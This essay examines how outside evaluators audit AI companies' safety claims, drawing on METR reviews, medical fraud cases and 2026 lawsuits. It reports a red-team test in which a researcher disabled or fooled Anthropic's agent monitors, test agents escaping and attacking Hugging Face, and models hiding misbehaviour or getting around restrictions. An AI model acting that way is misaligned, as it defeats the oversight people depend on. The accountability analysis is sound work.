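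Level 4 is difficult because an auditor has to know that the evidence is complete as well as genuine. A company might show an auditor every log of one model and not mention another model. An AI auditor would need something like Buchholz's own copy of his carbon measurements. Records of how much computing power the company's chips used might work, because the auditor could compare them with the company's list of training runs. Brundage and colleagues already include the allocation of computing power among the things auditors should see. They want AI companies, governments and philanthropists to pay for research that would make levels 3 and 4 practical.

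They also want auditors to attach conditions to their conclusions and withdraw a conclusion when a condition no longer holds, since an AI system can change within days or weeks. For example, METR's review of the August risk report appeared on 5 November and covered models from 15 July. By the time it was published, METR had already evaluated two newer models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

Several of the people behind the proposal work for METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI companies and would get more work if auditing became normal. That is a reason to check their recommendations carefully, but they also place the best existing audits on the lowest level, which does not flatter their employers.

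### Testing the safeguards directly

An evaluator can also attack a safeguard instead of reading an argument that it works. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report*.

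The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current AI agents do much of their planning in writing, which software can read, so METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for a current model to beat. But that conclusion depends on models continuing to write down their plans.

OpenAI allowed a similar test in October 2026. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. METR warned in the same month that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as any critical security system. The medical cases did not have this problem. The patients' files at Karolinska University Hospital contradicted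 Macchiarini because other people had written them and he could not change them. An evaluator who relies on an AI company's logs needs to know that the model could not have changed them.

This kind of test gives stronger evidence than a review because a successful attack shows that a safeguard has failed, whatever the company believes about it. An unsuccessful attack proves less, because someone with more than three weeks might have succeeded.

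### What other companies allow

METR has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic. OpenAI's answers to METR's checklist about GPT-5 in 2025 made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). OpenAI also let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol before release in June 2026.

The best direct comparison between companies comes from a pilot in February and March 2026, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and see private evidence about how the companies control AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose. The companies had no editorial control over METR's conclusions, according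 to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

In early 2026 all four companies accepted terms that were in some ways better than those Anthropic gave METR for individual reviews later that year. One reason may be that with a joint report, it is awkward to be the only company that refuses. It is also harder for a company to block a finding without the others noticing.

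Outside the joint pilot, METR's list of updates includes several reviews of Anthropic's and OpenAI's work but none devoted to Google, Meta or Amazon. Anthropic has therefore received more published criticism than companies that have let outsiders see less, so comparing companies by the number of faults METR has found would reward secrecy.

### Incidents that come to light late

A company that has a safety failure usually learns of it before anyone else and can decide when to tell the public. When AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed its role only after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. OpenAI may have needed time to work out what had happened, and an early announcement can help other attackers. But Hugging Face could report the incident only because its own systems were attacked. If an agent escapes its test environment but stays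 on the developer's computers, no outside victim can report it.

OpenAI then brought in METR, which published its investigation on 26 August. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written evidence about the incident to the US Senate on 30 September. OpenAI later dismissed the employee who had been METR's technical contact, for reasons that remain in dispute. The investigation produced much more public evidence than an ordinary review of a risk report, perhaps because the attack was already public and silence would have made OpenAI look worse. The Karolinska inquiries of 2016 were frank for much the same reason.

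METR had published suggestions on 28 July about which questions outside investigators should answer after such incidents, what access they might need and how they should share their findings. A standing team wouldn't have to negotiate access after an incident. Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators responsible for reporting incidents. To be useful, that duty needs a deadline and a recipient outside the company, because evaluators who need the company's permission to report will report no sooner than the company does.

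Anthropic's delay in disclosing the gap in its classifiers was of a different kind, because the company did not know about the gap. The most obvious remedy would have been regular outside tests of whether safeguards were switched on, which would not have required anyone to reveal how the safeguards work.

### How independent the evaluators are

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. Gyges compares METR with an accountant, who would normally have to step aside from auditing people they had dated or lived with. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees.

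Money is the least worrying of these connections. Anthropic did not pay METR for the November assessment or for its evaluation of Mythos 5.1. In August 2026 METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't need a company's fee to survive. But AI companies give it access and free tokens, the units in which they measure and sell use of their models. METR uses these for evaluations, research and engineering. Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that cannot do its work without a company's models and permission depends on that company to some extent, even if the company doesn't pay it.

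Auditors who do charge the company they audit would be more tempted to be lenient, because a harsh verdict could lose them the next contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. They also recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, and that people wait for a period before moving between AI companies and auditors.

Gyges is right to worry more about the choice of evaluator. Anthropic picked METR, offered the access and can presumably end it. The bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison answer to a regulator, and the bank can't dismiss them. Brundage and colleagues proposed two remedies, neither of which existed for AI at the time. Standard terms for every audit would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. A body that oversees auditors, like the one for accounting firms in the United States, could withdraw accreditation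 from those that did poor work.

Anthropic already has a small version of the remedy. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps oversee the company, can request an external review of the risk report. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August report and thought it should next time. A reviewer chosen by the trust would be less beholden to the managers who wrote the report.

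METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. It found a miscounted answer, told readers that a conclusion lacked adequate support and contradicted the company's confident statement about a threshold. A captured evaluator would probably have avoided all three. But in its reviews of October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, METR agreed each time that the risk was low.

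That agreement is stronger evidence if METR would have disagreed had the risk not been low. Suppose an evaluator calls the risk low in 95% of the cases where it is low, and in half of the cases where it isn't. Its agreement would multiply the odds that the risk is low by only 1.9. If it wrongly agreed in just 5% of the cases where the risk isn't low, its agreement would multiply the odds by 19. Outsiders cannot tell from a run of agreements which kind of evaluator METR is, because both kinds would usually have agreed if Anthropic's models were low-risk. The detailed criticism makes the stricter kind more likely, and publishing more of the evidence would let other experts judge for themselves.

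The shortage of qualified people makes the other problems harder to solve. Two and a half full-time staff took eleven weeks to study one question at one company. People at METR have argued in the past that companies' reluctance to grant access limited outside evaluation more than METR's own capacity did. That may have been right when access was scarce, but when a company does grant access, there must be enough evaluators to use it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

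Strict independence rules would further reduce the supply of evaluators. The people who best understand how a leading model works have often worked at a leading company or are friends with people who do, and a long waiting period would exclude many of them when they know most. Grant panels in heart stem-cell research were hard to fill for the same reason. Evaluators can reduce the problem by bringing in specialists from nearby fields, such as security experts to check a monitoring system, or statisticians, who can see that a staff survey of 16 people is too small without knowing any AI researchers.

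## Choosing which claims to audit, and punishing false ones

AI companies publish more claims than the few qualified evaluators can examine, and journals and universities have the same problem with papers, so someone has to choose which claims to audit. An audit compares a published claim with the raw evidence behind it, including evidence the claimant left out. In Anversa's case, an auditor could have asked Buchholz for his own copy of the carbon measurements. At an AI company, an auditor would read the logs of every test run, including runs left out of the system card.

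Some audits take very little expertise. Elliott recounts that the only signed consent form from Macchiarini's three Stockholm patients was dated two weeks after the operation. Anyone at the hospital who asked to see the form could have spotted the problem.

A penalty is whatever the claimant loses when an audit exposes a false claim, such as a job, a grant, money or liberty. Even a severe penalty does not deter cheats if nobody checks the evidence, and audits do little to deter them if those caught go unpunished.

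### Why most flagged claims are sound

Suppose that fabricators are behind 2% of breakthrough claims, and that a quick screen flags 80% of the fabricated claims and 10% of the sound ones. The screen could be a program that searches for altered images, or an editor with a list of warning signs. For 1,000 claims, the results would be:

| | Fabricated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
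| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flagged claims, about 14%, are fabricated, so treating a flag as an accusation would be wrong about six times out of seven. The screen is still useful because a flagged claim is seven times as likely to be fabricated as one picked at random.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of 2%. If fabricators produced 10% of the claims, about 47% of the flagged ones would be fabricated, but if they produced 0.5%, about 4% would be. Nobody knows the true rate among breakthrough claims, so we can't say how likely a flagged claim is to be fabricated.

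Inspectors should therefore examine the raw evidence behind each flagged claim. If they catch 80% of the fabrications they examine, checking all 114 flagged claims would expose about 13 of the 20 fabricated ones. Checking 114 claims chosen at random would expose about two.

Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly condemned 5% of the sound claims they examined, they would condemn about five honest researchers along with the 13 fabricators. A finding against a researcher needs a second examination, including the researcher's reply, before anyone announces it. Even a failed accusation can do lasting damage, as it did to Grinnemo's research funding.

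The Brauman committee wanted editors at *Science* to look harder at papers with surprising results or obvious political interest. Nearly every announcement from a leading AI company fits that description, so a screen for AI claims needs narrower warning signs. It could flag a claim if outsiders cannot use the model, if the company has not said how many attempts it made, or if the reported figure falls just short of the company's own danger threshold. Anthropic's statement that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", would have met the last condition. METR inspected that claim and found overconfidence that was worth correcting but far from fabrication.

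### When cheating stops paying

Suppose a false claim brings its maker a gain G if it survives. If an audit exposes it, the maker forfeits G and also suffers a loss L. Call the chance of an audit p, and the chance that an audit detects the falsehood d. The chance of exposure is then p × d, and the average return from cheating is (1 − pd)G − pdL. This falls below zero, and cheating stops paying, when

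p > G / (d(G + L)).

If the loss is four times the gain (G = 1 and L = 4) and audits detect 80% of false claims, auditors would have to examine more than 1 / (0.8 × 5), or 25%, of all claims. The threshold falls to 12.5% if the loss is nine times the gain, and rises to 62.5% if the loss only equals the gain.

The quality of the audit matters as much as the number of audits. If auditors rely on documents that the claimant prepared, a cheat can get false records past them, as Hwang's false DNA fingerprints got past *Science*. If auditors detect 40% of the false claims they check instead of 80%, the audit rate needed to make cheating unprofitable doubles to 50%. If they detected fewer than 20%, even auditing every claim would not be enough. The two lower assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues describe carry this risk because auditors take much of the evidence on trust.

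Screening claims first lets auditors deter fabrication with far fewer inspections. If fabricators have an 80% chance of being flagged, inspecting just under a third of the flagged claims gives each fabricator a 25% chance of being audited. That takes about 36 inspections per 1,000 claims, compared with 250 if auditors choose at random. But a careful cheat will learn what triggers the screen and avoid it, so auditors also need to inspect some unflagged claims at random, as the Brauman committee recommended.

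Frequent audits with moderate penalties work better than rare audits with ruinous ones, although in theory both deter equally well. Ruinous penalties would fall on the few honest people whom auditors wrongly condemn. People also tend to discount a small chance of disaster, especially if they have never seen it happen to a colleague.

These deterrents don't work on people who believe their own claims. For deterrence, d is the claimant's own estimate of how likely an audit is to find something wrong. Someone who is sure of a claim expects the audit to confirm it, so their d is close to zero and the audit rate needed to deter them is above 100%. Increasing the penalty hardly changes their behaviour, because they don't expect to be penalised. Macchiarini and Anversa may both have believed their claims.

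A person can believe a conclusion and still know that the evidence for it is false. Obokata may have sincerely believed in STAP cells, yet she drew a growth curve without counting any cells. A penalty for misreporting evidence might deter someone in her position, unlike a penalty for being wrong, and would also leave honest researchers free to make mistakes.

Only an audit helps when the people making a false claim sincerely believe it. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, describes how Anthropic told its Claude models during some tests that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the machines online, and three models got into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents were in April 2026, and Anthropic found them in late July. Nobody at the company had any reason to lie to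 the models, so a fine would not have deterred the false statement. Someone could have discovered the fault in minutes by trying to open a web page from a test machine.

### What the courts punished in medicine

None of the three main legal penalties in the medical cases punished a false scientific claim in itself. Macchiarini was sentenced to two and a half years for gross assault on patients, not for publishing his false papers, though the papers may have helped him keep operating. A surgeon who performed the same operations and reported every complication accurately could have received the same sentence.

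In October 2009 a court in Seoul convicted Hwang of embezzling research money and illegally buying human eggs, and gave him a suspended prison sentence. It acquitted him of fraud, the charge closest to the scientific claim. Prosecutors had accused him of using his fabricated results to raise money from companies.

The Brigham's $10 million settlement came closer to punishing the science. Advisory Board's *Harvard, Brigham and Women's call into question 31 papers* reports that the hospital itself told the US Department of Justice about allegations that Anversa and two members of his laboratory, Annarosa Leri and Jan Kajstura, knew or should have known that the laboratory's applications for federal grants contained falsified data. However, the case concerned the alleged use of false data to obtain public money, and would not have arisen from the journal articles alone. The hospital settled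 without a trial, so no court ruled on the allegations.

A scientist who falsifies a paper without harming a patient, misusing funds or applying for a grant is therefore likely to face only professional penalties, such as retraction and dismissal. These can end a career, but they often come late. Anversa was in his seventies when he left the Brigham in 2015, 14 years after his famous *Nature* paper. Scientists in a young laboratory competing for money can easily ignore a penalty that distant.

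Researchers may also gain more from a false claim than readers can see. According to Advisory Board, the American Heart Association corrected dozens of papers to disclose Anversa's connection with the company Autologous. Auditors assessing how tempting a false claim was should therefore ask about company interests as well as grants and promotions.

The settlement repaid the government, but much of the harm fell on people it did nothing to help. Jonathan Epstein, a cardiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, feared damage to a generation of young researchers who had entered the field because of apparently fraudulent papers.

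The Brigham case suggests punishing false claims that people use to obtain money, rather than prosecuting people over journal articles. Criminal courts are slow and poorly equipped to settle scientific disputes, and the threat of charges over articles would frighten honest researchers too. People who use data to obtain money make a specific statement to a specific payer, and investigators can compare that statement with the records. AI companies do this much more often than university laboratories, because they use their claims to sell products.

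### The law on AI companies' statements

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's models, and about whether the company follows its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it will manage such risks, according to the law firm DWT (2025). Lawmakers weakened the ban before passing it by exempting statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. That maximum applies to each violation, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it, as PolicyRisk notes.

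Under the deterrence formula, a $1 million fine may deter little. If the fine were a company's only loss, and auditors inspected every claim and caught 80% of the false ones, it would deter only false claims worth less than $4 million to the company. The original $10 million fine would have raised that limit to $40 million. A company could face several fines at once, and the damage to its reputation could cost much more, but the statutory penalty alone is small for a leading developer.

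SB 53 also doesn't cover capability claims unless they concern catastrophic risk. It would not have applied to Kevin Weil's post about the ten Erdős problems, however misleading the post was.

The first public accusation came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as a high cyber risk. Anyone can compare a company's conduct with its published framework, but a watchdog that finds a mismatch still has to persuade the attorney general to act.

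New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules. It bans false or misleading statements by all frontier developers, not only the largest, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers also may not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk, although statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The state's attorney general can sue over false statements (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). The maximum fine is $1 million, or $3 million for later violations, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*.

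Both laws may face federal challenges. An executive order President Trump signed in December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

#### The federal inquiry

Federal consumer protection law is older and covers a wider range of statements. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation had begun that summer. Axios was the first to report the subpoenas, in Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026)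 relays what a person familiar with the matter told Axios: each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for marketing materials as well as records of incidents and safeguards. Investigators can use these documents to compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew.

The FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices, including material statements or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Brinsa points out that FTC policy also requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. This requirement is very close to the definition of an inflated claim, because it depends on the evidence the company had at the time. A company that published a claim without that basis would break the rule even if the claim turned out to be true, and the agency would not have to prove intent to deceive.

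It is less clear which AI statements would count. As Brinsa notes, words like "sandboxed" and "monitored" may be harmless description in some contexts and testable product claims in others. A company that tells business customers that its agents run in contained environments has probably made a claim it must be able to support. A sentence about sabotage risk on page 90 of a risk report may never influence a customer's decision, so the agency would find it harder to call it material.

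The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but the test is harder to meet. It must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh that injury. General anxiety about advanced AI would not be enough. The FTC's investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and when Brinsa wrote in early October, the agency had not said whether it was pursuing deception, unfairness or both.

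#### The state lawsuits

State attorneys general have moved faster than the FTC. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The ten counts include fraudulent misrepresentation, and the penalties are up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026).

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI, using shared lawyers and long identical passages. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that OpenAI claimed without basis that its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states cite the ChatGPT app's age rating and what they say was a broken promise to devote more computing power to safety research. They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, helped people plan violence or suicide, and given dangerous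 medical advice. Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can demonstrate that they share human values. That would be a remarkable order from a state court in a consumer case, since there is no agreed way to do so.

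OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's claims that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or practical skills, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. We can learn little from an average about the few vulnerable users at the centre of the complaints, who may spend hours a day. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said no system is perfect. This is a fair answer to the charge that ChatGPT sometimes causes harm, but a weaker one to the charge that OpenAI overstated its safety. To judge the second charge, the courts need to know what OpenAI told parents and what evidence it had at the time.

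California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, makes still unproven allegations about the testing of unreleased models. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The state calls the assurances misleading and seeks penalties and court orders under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law.

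The front page of the complaint does not cite SB 53. One likely reason is that the attack, though serious, fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Unfair Competition Law is also broader. The attorney general's office warned in *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* that the law covers AI companies that deceive consumers and makes a breach of almost any other law grounds for a separate claim.

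OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he also said the company takes misalignment seriously and will continue to share information with the attorney general. His objection to being singled out has some merit. Axios reported in September, as Brinsa notes, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which models got around their restrictions or tried to. Most did no known harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke this behaviour. The state's figure of more than 80 losses of control is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran.

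But other companies' failures do not make OpenAI's assurances true. Four days before California filed its suit, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, as well as OpenAI, under the same unfair competition law, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

### Whether liability teaches companies to say less

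The main objection to punishing false statements is that companies may respond by saying less overall. Lawyers will advise executives to avoid discussing catastrophic risk in interviews, and researchers to delete frank paragraphs about it from system cards. The public would then know less than before, even if every remaining statement were accurate.

The 2026 lawsuits give companies good reason to think this way. The eight states used OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack as evidence against it, as Bernard and Hendrix note. The nonprofits' complaint lists incidents at several companies, including a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The FTC also plans to request information from METR, according to Brinsa. Companies let METR read private material partly because its staff are not government investigators. If a regulator can obtain METR's files, a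 cautious company may show METR less.

Laws that punish companies for breaking their own frameworks create a similar problem, because a company can lower its risk of being fined by promising less or wording its promises vaguely.

The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith partly answers the objection. It protects an executive whose honest estimate turns out to be wrong, and it should reassure researchers who write about uncertain risks. But lawyers know that judges and juries will decide years later, after something has gone wrong, what was reasonable.

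Required disclosure is a better answer, because a company cannot avoid liability by staying silent on a subject it must report. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and any role outside evaluators played, according to DWT. The requirement would be more effective if it specified details that are hard to state vaguely, such as the number of test runs, the number of failures and the date on which someone last confirmed that each safeguard was working. Reporting that date would probably have shortened the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers.

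Penalties should also be much lower for companies that promptly report their own failures. Otherwise the formula discourages disclosure, because admitting a fault raises a company's chance of exposure to 100%. The Brigham reported the allegations to the government itself, and it would have had less reason to do so if it had expected the same treatment whether or not it came forward. A regulator could also agree not to base penalties on what a company tells an outside evaluator, unless the company lied to the evaluator or kept the problem from the public.

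The objection is weaker for advertising. If a company stops telling parents that a chatbot is safe because it cannot support the claim, parents lose nothing of value. The objection is strongest for voluntary technical reports, which describe faults that outsiders would not otherwise hear about. A sensible rule would be strict about claims that sell a product and lenient about admissions of error, but the 2026 suits draw on both kinds of statement. If courts treat OpenAI's incident reports mainly as confessions, other companies will probably publish shorter ones.
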